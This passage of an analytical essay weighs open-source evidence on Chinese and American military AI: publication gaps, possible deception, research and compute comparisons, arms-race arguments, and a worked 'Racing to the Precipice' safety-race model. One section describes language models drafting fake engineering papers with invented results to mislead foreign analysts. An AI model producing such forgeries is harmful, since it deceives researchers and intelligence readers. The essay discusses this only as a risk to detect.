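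Chinese analysts face new barriers too. Brussee notes that the United States blocks users in mainland China and Hong Kong from various government and military websites. In October 2025 most large American news organisations gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new rules on how reporters gather information. But the American military still has to answer to courts, auditors and Congress.

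### The missing fission papers

A lack of publications can be strong evidence of secret work in the right conditions. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked through American physics journals in a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron, and he wanted to know how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response and hardly anything about nuclear fission. The well-known physicists who had worked on fission had stopped publishing about it. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

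He was right. American physicists had begun holding back papers on fission in 1940, and by 1942 their government was paying for research on a bomb.

The inference worked because Flyorov knew roughly what the journals should have contained. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, the first year after its discovery. It was the most exciting subject in their field, so they were unlikely to have all lost interest suddenly. The journals were still printing other physics, so the war had not shut them down. Flyorov also knew the field well enough to notice which physicists were missing. Many physicists had left their laboratories to work on radar, which could also have explained the missing papers, but that would have reduced the number of papers on many subjects, not just fission.

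In terms of the earlier calculation on silence, missing papers were very likely if the Americans had a secret programme and very unlikely if they did not. But Flyorov could not tell from the gap in the journals how far the Americans had got. In April 1942 nobody had yet built a working reactor or a bomb. Soviet leaders also had reports from spies in Britain, so they did not have to rely on his reasoning alone.

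### Subjects missing from PLA writing

Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors wrote little about several dangers that Western specialists discuss often. These include AI helping to spread weapons of mass destruction, people losing control of AI systems, political instability, and AI causing a conflict to escalate. Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell why, but offer three possible reasons. The PLA may not be interested in these dangers or may not appreciate them. It may confine the discussion to classified or internal journals. Or it may regard at least some of them as a matter for civilian researchers.

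Flyorov's conditions mostly do not hold here. He noticed that papers had stopped appearing, whereas Wang and colleagues studied only 19 months and did not show that PLA authors had once written a lot about these subjects in the same journals. An engineering journal such as *Tactical Missile Technology* would probably contain little about escalation even if generals were worried about it.

Wang and colleagues may therefore have missed some discussion because of where they looked. Bresnick's search for "strategic stability" found Chinese experts who worried about escalation, and *PLA Daily* published Rong and Hu's doubts about controlling AGI during the period that Wang and colleagues covered. That article shows that the subject was not forbidden, though one article doesn't contradict their finding of "relatively little research".

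The three reasons would leave different traces:

| Possible reason | What outsiders would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The PLA is not interested, or underrates the dangers | Officers at unofficial dialogues have little to say about them; internal textbooks that surface later leave them out |
| The discussion takes place in classified or internal journals | Open articles stop at about the same time; specialists keep their posts but publish nothing; open papers cite texts that foreigners can't obtain |
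| The PLA leaves the dangers to civilians | PLA authors cite civilian safety rules; officers help to write those rules, or refer foreigners' questions to civilian colleagues |

The available evidence is inconclusive. Chinese civilians discuss some of these dangers, for example in the AI safety framework that the country's internet regulator issued in September 2025. That fits the third reason, but civilians might also be writing about these dangers because the PLA has neglected them. A simple first test would be to repeat Bresnick's search on articles from 2024 and 2025. If articles on escalation had become much rarer while the rest of the literature grew, secrecy would look more likely.

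Writers may also censor themselves without being ordered to. Victor reports that Chinese civilian and military experts have admitted to American scholars that they censor themselves and are reluctant to give senior officials bad news. An officer might be free to write about escalation in general but think it unwise to suggest that the PLA's own systems could cause it.

One PLA paper fits this explanation. Shi Haiming of NUDT and two co-authors warned in 2024 that AI weapons could start an arms race and make military intervention abroad more tempting. Their example, which Wang and colleagues quote, is "an individual hegemonic country", a common Chinese term for the United States. One paper proves little, but researchers could collect every PLA article on AI and escalation and record whose weapons cause the escalation in each. If the weapons are nearly always American, the authors probably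 see limits on what they can say about their own side.

A topic can be missing from PLA publications for reasons other than censorship or deception. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", although Chinese civilian regulators have written many rules on what AI may generate. They suggest that the PLA may take political reliability for granted.

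Individual papers can also go missing for ordinary reasons. In 2024 CNKI temporarily removed some journal articles to check their copyright, according to California Digital Library. MLex's *China's largest academic database bars AI authors, igniting debate over copyright* (2026) reported that by July 2026 CNKI was removing papers that named AI systems such as DeepSeek as authors. Before concluding that a laboratory's work has become secret, an analyst should check whether other laboratories' papers have also disappeared from the same journals.

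A better match for Flyorov's case would be a group of engineers who published on swarms every few months for years and then stopped, while they kept their jobs and similar groups kept publishing. The analyst would still have to rule out a reorganisation, an investigation or a new research topic. Even then, the silence would suggest only that the work had become sensitive, which doesn't mean it had succeeded.

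### Do Chinese authors write to mislead foreigners?

Western writers often quote Sun Tzu's line that all warfare is based on deception to argue that nobody should trust what the PLA publishes. *Evaluating China's New Military Transparency and Openness*, Yang Wang's study for the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, gives more specific evidence. On 28 October 2013, several leading Chinese newspapers suddenly put the country's nuclear submarines on their front pages. The photographs seemed to show the decades-old first generation of missile submarines, and the media did not describe the newer ones in service.

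The tone also depended on the language. *China Daily* told English readers that Chinese submarine technology lagged behind that of the United States, Russia, Britain and France. The Chinese-language *Huanqiu Times* quoted Rear Admiral Yin Zhuo as saying it was at about the same level as that of Britain and France. In another case, a provincial vice governor announced that China had completed its fourth generation of nuclear submarines, and Yin then said there were only three generations.

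These examples are good evidence that Chinese media choose what to reveal and adjust the message to the reader, but weaker evidence of planned lies. The vice governor may have been confused or boasting, and if the claim was meant to deceive foreigners, correcting it in public would have undermined it. The examples also all come from news coverage of a nuclear deterrent, which can only deter if other countries know about it, whereas an article on how drones should divide up their targets isn't meant to deter anyone.

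The main argument against suspecting deception is that most PLA writing is for Chinese professionals who have to learn from it. If *The Science of Military Strategy* were filled with false ideas to fool a few hundred foreign specialists, it would also miseducate China's own officers. Engineers who published fake results to mislead Americans would also mislead the Chinese engineers who tried to build on them.

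The restrictions on access are evidence against deliberate deception. Beijing has spent years making it harder for foreigners to read Chinese theses and journals, which suggests that officials think the contents are true enough to be useful. If Beijing were using these publications to deceive foreigners, it would want foreigners to read them.

But the need to teach officers discourages only false statements, not omissions. The PLA can drop a chapter from the public edition of a book and teach it from a restricted one. That argument also doesn't apply to texts written for foreigners. Exovera's *Analysis of the PRC's MND Websites* (2025) quotes China's defence ministry as saying that its website is meant to "display the good image of the Chinese military". As Beijing closes professional sources and keeps such websites open, the share of public material written with foreigners in mind has probably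 grown.

### False documents made with AI

A convincing fake engineering paper used to take a competent engineer days or weeks to write, but a language model can now draft one in minutes, with equations, references and invented test results. The forger could then plant it on an obscure website or offer it to a foreign researcher as a leak. Keeping it out of the journals that Chinese engineers use means it could deceive Americans without misleading anyone in the PLA.

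PLA researchers worry about Americans deceiving them too. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes a 2023 article by researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences. The researchers warned that rivals could use AI to create fake technical documents and mislead Chinese intelligence about foreign defence technology. In 2024, NUDT researchers wrote that deepfakes were a serious problem for anyone collecting intelligence from the internet.

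Haver infers that Chinese counterintelligence could do the same to Western analysts. This is plausible because people who fear a method clearly understand it. But the study does not identify any case in which China has done it, so for now the possibility justifies checking documents but not dismissing them.

AI can also distort the record when nobody means to deceive. The papers CNKI removed in 2026 disclosed their AI authors, but other researchers have presumably used AI without saying so. If AI makes papers quicker to write, the number of papers on swarms could rise sharply without anyone doing more research on them.

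Analysts can check whether a paper's authors have published before, whether their institute has the equipment they describe, whether others have since built on the results, and whether a library holds a printed copy. These checks take time, and a careful forger could use the names of real engineers. Copies that libraries saved before 2022 are the safest, because no language model could then write a convincing engineering paper, but they are the least useful for judging what the PLA can do today.

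## Can the open record show which military is ahead?

People who say that China or the United States is ahead in military AI usually point to one of six things: research papers, purchases, computing power and AI models, drone production, combat experience, or speed of adoption. Most of these describe a whole country better than its armed forces, and no single country leads on all six.

### Papers and citations

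China publishes much more AI research than the United States. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index survey, Chinese researchers wrote 17.8 per cent of the world's AI papers in 2024 and Americans 7.3 per cent. Chinese papers also received 20.6 per cent of citations, against 12.6 per cent for American ones. The United States still led among the year's 100 most-cited papers, by 46 to 41, but in 2021 it had led by 64 to 33.

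These figures cover only papers in English, so they probably understate China's output. The survey also could not assign a country to 39 per cent of the papers, and it does not separate military work from civilian work.

Papers have also become a worse guide to what companies can do, because a company that keeps its best methods secret can drop out of the citation rankings even if it hasn't fallen behind. Companies wrote 17 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2021 and only six in 2024, yet they produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025.

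ASPI, an Australian research institute, counts the most-cited tenth of papers in 74 technologies. China led in 69 of them for 2021 to 2025, according to ASPI's March 2026 update. In robotics and autonomous systems, China published more than three times as many of these papers as its nearest competitor. ASPI says it measures research effort, not a country's current level of technology.

The difference matters because a country may publish a lot on a subject in order to catch up. Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research* quotes ASPI's own researchers making this point about an earlier update. In that update, for example, China dominated research on advanced aircraft engines, but the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) includes foreign engines for a Chinese training jet among the country's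 arms imports.

### Purchases

In 2023 CSET published a direct comparison of what the two militaries were buying. Its researchers took purchase records that the Pentagon and the PLA had published between April and November 2020. They found 300 American and 119 Chinese AI contracts, and looked at seven areas:

- intelligent and autonomous vehicles;
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance;
- predictive maintenance and logistics;
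- information and electronic warfare;
- simulation and training;
- command and control;
- automatic target recognition.

The two militaries were giving similar attention to similar uses of AI, especially vehicles and surveillance. Neither seemed to be buying much AI for command and control, though CSET warned that this finding might be a result of its data and method. Both have since shown plenty of interest in command and control software, the Americans with Maven and the PLA in its requests for decision support.

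The suppliers were similar too. Both militaries spread their contracts widely, the Pentagon among 249 suppliers and the PLA among 102. Universities were the clearest difference, winning 14 per cent of the Chinese contracts and 3 per cent of the American ones.

The comparison is good evidence that the two militaries had similar priorities in 2020, but it shows little about which was getting better products. The gap between 300 and 119 does not show an American lead, because the two bureaucracies buy and publish in different ways. CSET's earlier study of Chinese equipment contracts had counted 343 for 2020, so the total depends heavily on what researchers include. Many records also did not fit any of the seven areas, and the pandemic was disrupting business in both countries.

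Spending is even harder to compare. In the earlier study, CSET judged that the PLA was investing roughly as much in AI as the American military. The PLA awards from 2023 and 2024 can't be used to update that judgement because they leave out secret purchases.

In the newest spending estimate, a Washington consultancy estimates that the PLA spent $158 billion on procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, 4 December 2026). This total covers all military equipment, so we can't tell from it how much went on AI.

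### Computing power and models

The United States has a large lead over China in AI computing power. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch also expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

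Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain, but probably not by enough to change the result. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. If the highest estimate is right, the total would be nearer 3 million, which is still only about 17 per cent of the roughly 17 million in the world at the time.

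However, most of this computing power does not belong to the military in either country. Five American companies own about 71 per cent of the world's total. They could help the Pentagon train a leading model or run one for millions of users. But software that recognises a ship from a drone has to run on the drone's own small computer, where a national lead in data centres is much less useful.

The difference between the best models is smaller. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, though that figure is already old for this field. The United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30. Stanford HAI's web page for the same survey gives 59 and 35, which is almost the same ratio.

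A country's best AI models are a poor guide to what its military can use. The leading American model in March 2026 came from Anthropic, which Hegseth designated a supply-chain risk that month. PLA units can download Chinese models without needing anyone's permission. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers had also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. A better American model may therefore help both militaries.

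### Drone production

The Pentagon had ordered 22,320 systems under its drone initiative, and fewer than 3,000 had arrived by mid-2026, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute. By comparison, Ukraine built about 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025, though many of them were small and simple.

There seems to be no public count of the drones the PLA receives. China makes drones in large numbers and installs more industrial robots than any other country, so it could probably build military drones faster than the United States. But neither country's production figures show how many drones have trained operators or can coordinate with one another.

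### Combat experience

The United States has a clear advantage in wartime experience with military AI. American forces used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, and the PLA has no recent war of its own to learn from. The Pentagon can therefore learn from what its software got wrong in combat, if it keeps and studies the records.

Experience against Iran may not carry over to a war with China, which could attack American satellites and networks much more heavily. Jones and colleagues write that every military, including the American one, would face serious difficulties in a war against another major power. They expect command to be one of the PLA's difficulties. The purges have removed many operational commanders, and in each Chinese unit a military commander and a political commissar both have authority. The two could disagree in the middle of a battle, and faster software would not settle the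 disagreement.

### Speed of adoption

Adoption may be the most important of the six measures, since an unused system helps no one, but it is also the hardest to compare. The Pentagon has published some figures on AI use, and in June 2026 fewer than half of its employees were using AI. There is no equivalent figure for the PLA.

The published timescale for the PLA is much shorter than the Pentagon's, but the two cover different stages of buying technology. Many PLA units wanted a finished product within three to six months of signing a contract, whereas Stanley said it could take the Pentagon 18 months to go from inviting proposals to getting permission to run software on military networks. The Chinese figure is a deadline that suppliers may miss, and it starts only after a unit has chosen a supplier. The American figure includes choosing the supplier and getting security approval. Finding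 out which military is faster would require following a similar product through both systems.

Other evidence of Chinese adoption is indirect. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) describes a congressional finding that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The visits suggest the unit was interested in Zhipu's models, but it is not publicly known what the visitors discussed or whether the unit now uses the company's software.

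### Three assessments

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, the CSET researchers who studied the PLA's requests for proposals, make the strongest case that China is gaining. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article for *Foreign Affairs*, they argue that the PLA is trying many inexpensive ideas with existing technology rather than waiting for breakthroughs. They say it expects small improvements to add up and should learn even from the ideas that fail. They also point to subsidies and tax incentives that encourage civilian companies to adapt their products for defence.

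They do not say that China is ahead. They credit the United States with critical advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience, and expect China's efforts to keep the gap narrow. (The advantage in talent may be shrinking. The United States still has the most AI researchers, but Stanford HAI found that the number moving there had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.)

Their evidence that the PLA is experimenting is stronger than their evidence that the experiments are working. They write that "the PLA is delivering", but their first example is a swarm capability it is *developing* to identify, track and attack an enemy. A unit also learns from failures only if somebody tests the product properly and reports the result honestly.

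The article is more convincing on how the two programmes differ. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul found PLA requests that closely resemble American plans for cheap drones and for connecting the services' networks. But many American decision-support projects deal with planning and managing forces, while the PLA also wants software to predict unrest and influence foreign opinion. The three writers worry that the PLA may use AI in place of inexperienced officers. If it did, it might adopt AI faster than the Americans and make worse decisions.

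John Lee was more sceptical in *Overtaking on the Curve?* (2023), a study for a German military university. He wrote that most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones thought the PLA was "far from implementing revolutionary uses" of AI. In his view, the PLA was still improving how it processed information and getting more out of existing systems, while struggling with the reforms and basic skills it would need to use AI well.

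One of Lee's arguments is rather weak. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, it said China was using advanced computing to improve military planning, logistics, radar and weapons design. Lee takes this as further evidence that the PLA had not gone beyond such uses. But American officials were explaining the restrictions, and had no need to list everything the PLA could do.

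Lee's better evidence is about organisation. A 2018 Chinese assessment found that the PLA lacked AI tools to process all the information its sensors collected, and a 2021 survey of state media found no official agreement on what AI fundamentally was. Most of this evidence is now at least five years old. Lee also wrote before the PLA became interested in DeepSeek, though using DeepSeek to translate documents does not revolutionise how a unit fights.

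Lee and the CSET researchers disagree less than they seem to. The PLA could be trying out AI almost everywhere, as the purchase notices suggest, without having changed how it would fight.

The Department of Defense's annual report on China's military gives the official American view. The latest edition, published in December 2025, mostly describes 2024. It warns that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military AI and other technologies, and says the PLA was still working out the theory, doctrine and operational concepts for intelligentized warfare. It judges that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with American ones in 2024, but that China remained behind the West in the most advanced AI chips.

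The Pentagon's judgement carries some weight because it has secret intelligence that outside researchers lack. But readers can't check that intelligence, and in the pages on AI the Pentagon doesn't say how many units have any particular system or rank the two militaries in AI.

### Why each side says it is behind

Chinese military writers often describe the PLA as behind the United States. China's last defence white paper, from 2019, also described it that way and warned that the country could suffer a "technological surprise". Lee takes his title from a phrase used by the head of the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, who hoped that AI would let China overtake on the curve. The phrase implies that China was still behind.

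American writers more often say that their lead in AI is shrinking, or that China is ahead in some related area such as factories or spending. The usual recommendation is that the government should spend more, buy faster or remove some restriction. The CSET researchers want the Pentagon to prototype "with greater urgency". ASPI uses its figures to argue for pooling research money with Europe.

Fear of falling behind helps to win budgets, but writers can exaggerate the danger without being cynical. Officers see their own side's failures every week, such as radios that don't work and contracts that are two years late, but they see the other side mainly through parades, company brochures and successful tests. Military planners also have good reason to be pessimistic, because underestimating an enemy can lose a war, while overestimating one usually wastes money.

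A general statement that "we are behind" is therefore weak evidence. Officers and officials would probably make it whether or not it was true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, like that of the papers on swarms. The two sides' complaints also don't necessarily contradict each other. A Chinese engineer who worries about chips and an American admiral who worries about drone factories could both be right.

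Statements that go against the writer's interests are more informative. The Pentagon could more easily justify its budget if the PLA had already mastered intelligentized warfare, so its judgement that the PLA was still developing the doctrine deserves some trust. The CSET researchers, who want the Pentagon to move faster, also deserve some trust when they acknowledge that it has important advantages.

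Accusing a source of exaggerating for money doesn't show that its claims are wrong. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators have repeatedly accused ASPI of promoting a "China threat" narrative. Such a motive may explain why ASPI talks about monopolies, but other researchers can still count the papers. *Pacific Dialogue*, in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, links the Pentagon's report to the American defence budget. Yet the magazine notes that the Senate passed the year's defence bill before the report appeared, which would be late for an attempt to influence it. Congress also requires the Pentagon to produce such a report every year.

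### What the record can rank

Some narrower comparisons are well supported, and others are little more than guesses.

| Comparison | What the open record supports |
|---|---|
| AI computing power in each country | The United States is far ahead |
| Amount of AI research published in English | China is well ahead |
| Use of AI for targeting in a major war | The United States has done it, and the PLA has no comparable experience |
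| Priorities in AI purchases | Similar in 2020 |
| Capacity to build drones | China is probably ahead, but there is no public count for the PLA |
| Speed of adoption | Too little evidence from China to tell |
| Quality of fielded military AI | Too little evidence from either side to tell |

To combine these into one ranking, an analyst would have to decide how much weight to give each, which depends on the war. Jones and colleagues think the PLA would struggle to supply and sustain forces far from China, and call submarine warfare its "Achilles' heel". But the Pentagon thinks that large numbers of Chinese missiles could seriously disrupt American forces around Taiwan. Drone factories would matter more in a war that lasted a year than in one that lasted a week. An analyst could therefore rank either country first from the same figures, depending on the war they assumed.

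The advantages also depend on one another, so adding them up would be misleading. American computing power is of little use to a unit that has lost its connection to the data centre, and a slow chain of command would make a large Chinese stock of drones less useful. The most important measure would be how well each side's software, networks and people work together while an enemy tries to disrupt them. Neither military publishes that information, and neither can know it with much confidence until the two fight each other.

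## Do these publications feed an arms race?

Since neither military can measure the other's AI, planners on each side have to rely partly on what the other publishes. A Chinese planner can read Hegseth's order to move faster, and an American planner can read PLA articles on shorter kill chains. Each could reasonably conclude that their own side needs to hurry.

In what political scientists call a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. An arms race is a narrower concept, which the political scientist Michael Wallace defined in 1979 as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic politics. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent and sometimes as much as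 25. The usual examples are the British and German navies before 1914 and the American and Soviet nuclear forces.

Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), thinks military AI fails this test. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) accepts that China and the United States are rivals of comparable strength who watch each other closely. But he argues that AI is like electricity, a technology with many military uses rather than a weapon, and that spending on military AI is far too small for an arms race.

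### Spending, deployment and motives

Scharre's main figure is an outside estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, he gave a similar figure of roughly 1 per cent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition".

Wallace asked about growth, which these percentages don't directly measure. The Pentagon's requests for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. That is about 31 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, three times Wallace's threshold. But Wallace meant total military spending, and an extra $1 billion is about 0.14 per cent of a $700 billion budget. The figures also vary by source, since the outside estimate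 for 2020 is six times the Pentagon's request for 2021.

There is even less evidence on China. The value of the PLA's published AI contracts rose by 12.5 per cent, just over the threshold, but those contracts account for only a small part of China's military spending.

Scharre argued that counting private investment in AI would weaken the case for an arms race, because most of it has nothing to do with weapons. That is probably still true, but Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, describes a "boom" in investment in defence technology and in AI with both civilian and military uses.

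The systems deployed so far give little support to the idea of an arms race. In a race to field weapons, one would expect each side to respond quickly to the other's new systems. All the American combatant commands use Maven, but no public source shows a Chinese equivalent in general service nine years after Maven began. The Pentagon's drone orders have also arrived slowly for a country that believes it is in an arms race.

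The stated motives are mixed. In his January memorandum for the Department of War, Hegseth calls military AI a race several times and "the AI arms race" once. He never mentions China, only "adversaries" and "the enemy", and writes that the race is "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. Chinese planners also have domestic motives, such as making up for commanders whom Xi does not trust. Wallace's definition of an arms race excludes growth that comes from domestic pressures, which outsiders can't easily separate from fear of a rival.

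In the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2024), Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, argues that a race is under way. He bases this more on how the two countries have responded to each other than on their budgets. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Triolo considers the plan aspirational, but American officials took it as a direct challenge. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, with the stated aim of keeping Chinese companies from building the most advanced models. Beijing then sped up its efforts to make its own chips.

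This is a cycle of action and reaction, and a published plan helped to start it. But most of it concerns chips and commercial models, so it is better evidence of a technology race than of a race in weapons. Scharre also thinks a technology race may exist, and the two men largely agree on the facts. He objects to the term "arms race" mainly because he thinks a government that hears its rival use it may skip safety tests to keep up.

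### The dangers without an arms race

A security dilemma can be dangerous even if nobody spends much. Making a rival less secure isn't always bad, because a rival that feels weaker may be less likely to attack. It becomes harmful when the rival's response leaves both states worse off. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. The gas increased suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage.

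With AI, the equivalent might be speed. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, asked in 2016 what the United States should do if an enemy let machines decide and they turned out to be faster, "even if they're bad". An army that keeps people in charge might lose to a worse but quicker opponent, so it would feel pressure to automate too. If both sides did so, neither would gain an advantage, and both would find it harder to stop a battle from spreading. Automated trading has created a similar problem in stock markets, where it has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators now halt trading when prices move too fast, but there is no equivalent authority in war.

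The other danger is that militaries field systems before they are ready. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. A funding deadline was enough to make managers skip tests, even though no other country was racing the United States to build such an aircraft. Rivalry with China would add to this pressure.

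Beliefs about a rival's standards can make this worse. Scharre writes that China and Russia are "undoubtedly" less concerned than the United States about ethics and safety. An official who believes that may expect China to field systems sooner and want to skip tests to keep up. The worries that Bresnick found among Chinese experts suggest that it is too simple. (Hegseth's impatience with testing also makes the comparison less flattering to the United States than it was in 2021.)

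### Who is reacting to whom?

PLA publications show the clearest signs of a reaction, because their writers name the American programmes they are studying. Larry Wortzel, the former army attaché in Beijing, writes in the same issue of the American Foreign Policy Council's journal that the American military has been the PLA's main model. One example is "mosaic warfare", DARPA's idea of using AI to direct many separate sensors and weapons at once. *PLA Daily* carried an article on it in 2021, and *China Military Science* analysed its key technologies in 2022. About a third of the articles in one 2024 issue of *China Military Science* dealt with AI in kill chains and examined in detail how American forces use it.

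Wortzel sees both admiration and concern in this writing, though the admiration is easier to document. Chen Yanbiao, writing for the Academy of Military Sciences, traced American command systems from the 1970s onwards and called the PLA "somewhat backward" by comparison. But copying the United States does not necessarily mean responding to a threat, since an army with no quarrel with it might also study the country with the most experience of military AI.

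Other PLA authors treat American AI as a danger. Shi Haiming and his co-authors, for example, thought AI weapons would tempt a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad, presumably because a government that sends machines risks fewer of its own soldiers. If PLA planners share this fear, each new American drone programme gives them another reason to want their own. The paper does not show that planners share the fear, or that it led to any weapons purchases.

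In the United States, the reaction to Chinese texts is clearest in Congress and among its advisers. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI had already invoked the Manhattan Project in 2017, when he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

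Two months after the commission's recommendation, *PLA Daily* published Rong and Hu's article on AGI. The timing is weak evidence that the article was Beijing's response, even though it predicts that AGI will create new security dilemmas. The article mentions neither the commission nor any American programme, and Rong and Hu's column had been running for years. People in both countries had been using the same chatbots and reading the same scientists' warnings, which is enough to explain why both took an interest in AGI that winter.

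Much of the apparent exchange may be parallel interest of this kind. CSET found that the two militaries were buying similar kinds of AI in 2020. They may have been copying each other, or looking at the same commercial products and choosing the obvious uses. To show that one was reacting to the other, an analyst would need more specific evidence, such as an author citing the rival's programme or officials citing it to justify a budget. American chip controls provide such evidence, because officials explained them by describing the Chinese military's use of advanced computing. Hegseth's memorandum is weaker evidence, although he may name China in the classified annex.

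An anecdote in Transformer is the most direct evidence of harm from a published text. In July 2025 the White House issued an AI plan that began by announcing a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai around that time, a Chinese participant said that this opening made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The remark came from one unnamed person and was passed on by an American researcher who was there, but it describes a plausible way that words alone could do harm, by weakening the people on the other side who want to be careful.

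### Is the race in AGI real?

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, the Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, that the country's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. They argue that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of a Chinese victory to argue against regulation.

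Later evidence mostly supports them on Beijing's priorities. Transformer reported that in its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and that the government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. But much of the article relies on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent confirmation.

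His point about companies' interests is well documented. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon. Lawfare describes politicians and companies making the same argument against strict regulation. The warnings may still be true, since a company can profit from a real danger.

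Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector, so his argument does not rule out a secret military project, which could exist without appearing in an economic plan. But training a leading model takes a great many scarce chips, so a project large enough to compete with the American companies would be hard to hide completely, though a smaller one would not.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is also about AGI, not military AI in general. He could be right that Beijing isn't racing to build AGI even if the PLA is working hard to catch up with the Americans in targeting, drones and command software. American writers confuse the two when they cite a PLA request for drone software as evidence of a race to AGI. Sceptics would make the same mistake if they took the lack of an AGI project to mean that the PLA is relaxed about AI.

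Ó hÉigeartaigh's greatest worry is that the story that China is racing could become self-fulfilling. If American officials act as though it is true, Chinese officials may decide that they have to race. Better information about China ought to help, but one well-known mathematical model suggests that it could also make matters worse.

### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model works like this:

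1. Each team has a *capability*, a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of *safety* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.
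5. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the *enmity* between the teams. At an enmity of 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The three researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium at three levels of information. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice. One example has two teams (n = 2), an enmity of 1 (e = 1) and µ = 2.

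Suppose neither team knows its own capability or the other's, so each has an even chance of winning. If one lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point (0.01 ÷ 2). But it also adds a 1 per cent chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

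If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then in equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability, so weaker teams take more risk. The stronger team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

Finally, suppose both capabilities are *public*. The stronger team only has to make overtaking it pointless for the weaker one, and it does this by setting its safety equal to the gap between them divided by the enmity (up to a maximum of 1). If the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.0, the gap is 0.5 and so is the leader's safety. The weaker team could catch up only by giving up safety altogether, which would guarantee a disaster. Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, the risk is:

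(µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ (e(n + 1)µⁿ) − µ ÷ (e(n + 1)) + 1

With the numbers above, this is 1/12 − 2/3 + 1 = 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

Learning the rival's capability raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. A team with a capability of 1.5 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.75. If it learns that the rival's capability is 1.0, it lowers its safety level to 0.5. If it learns that the rival is far behind, at 0.4, it can choose complete safety. On average, the safety lost when a team learns that its rival is close outweighs the safety gained when it learns that its rival is far behind.

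The same formulas give different results for other values:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
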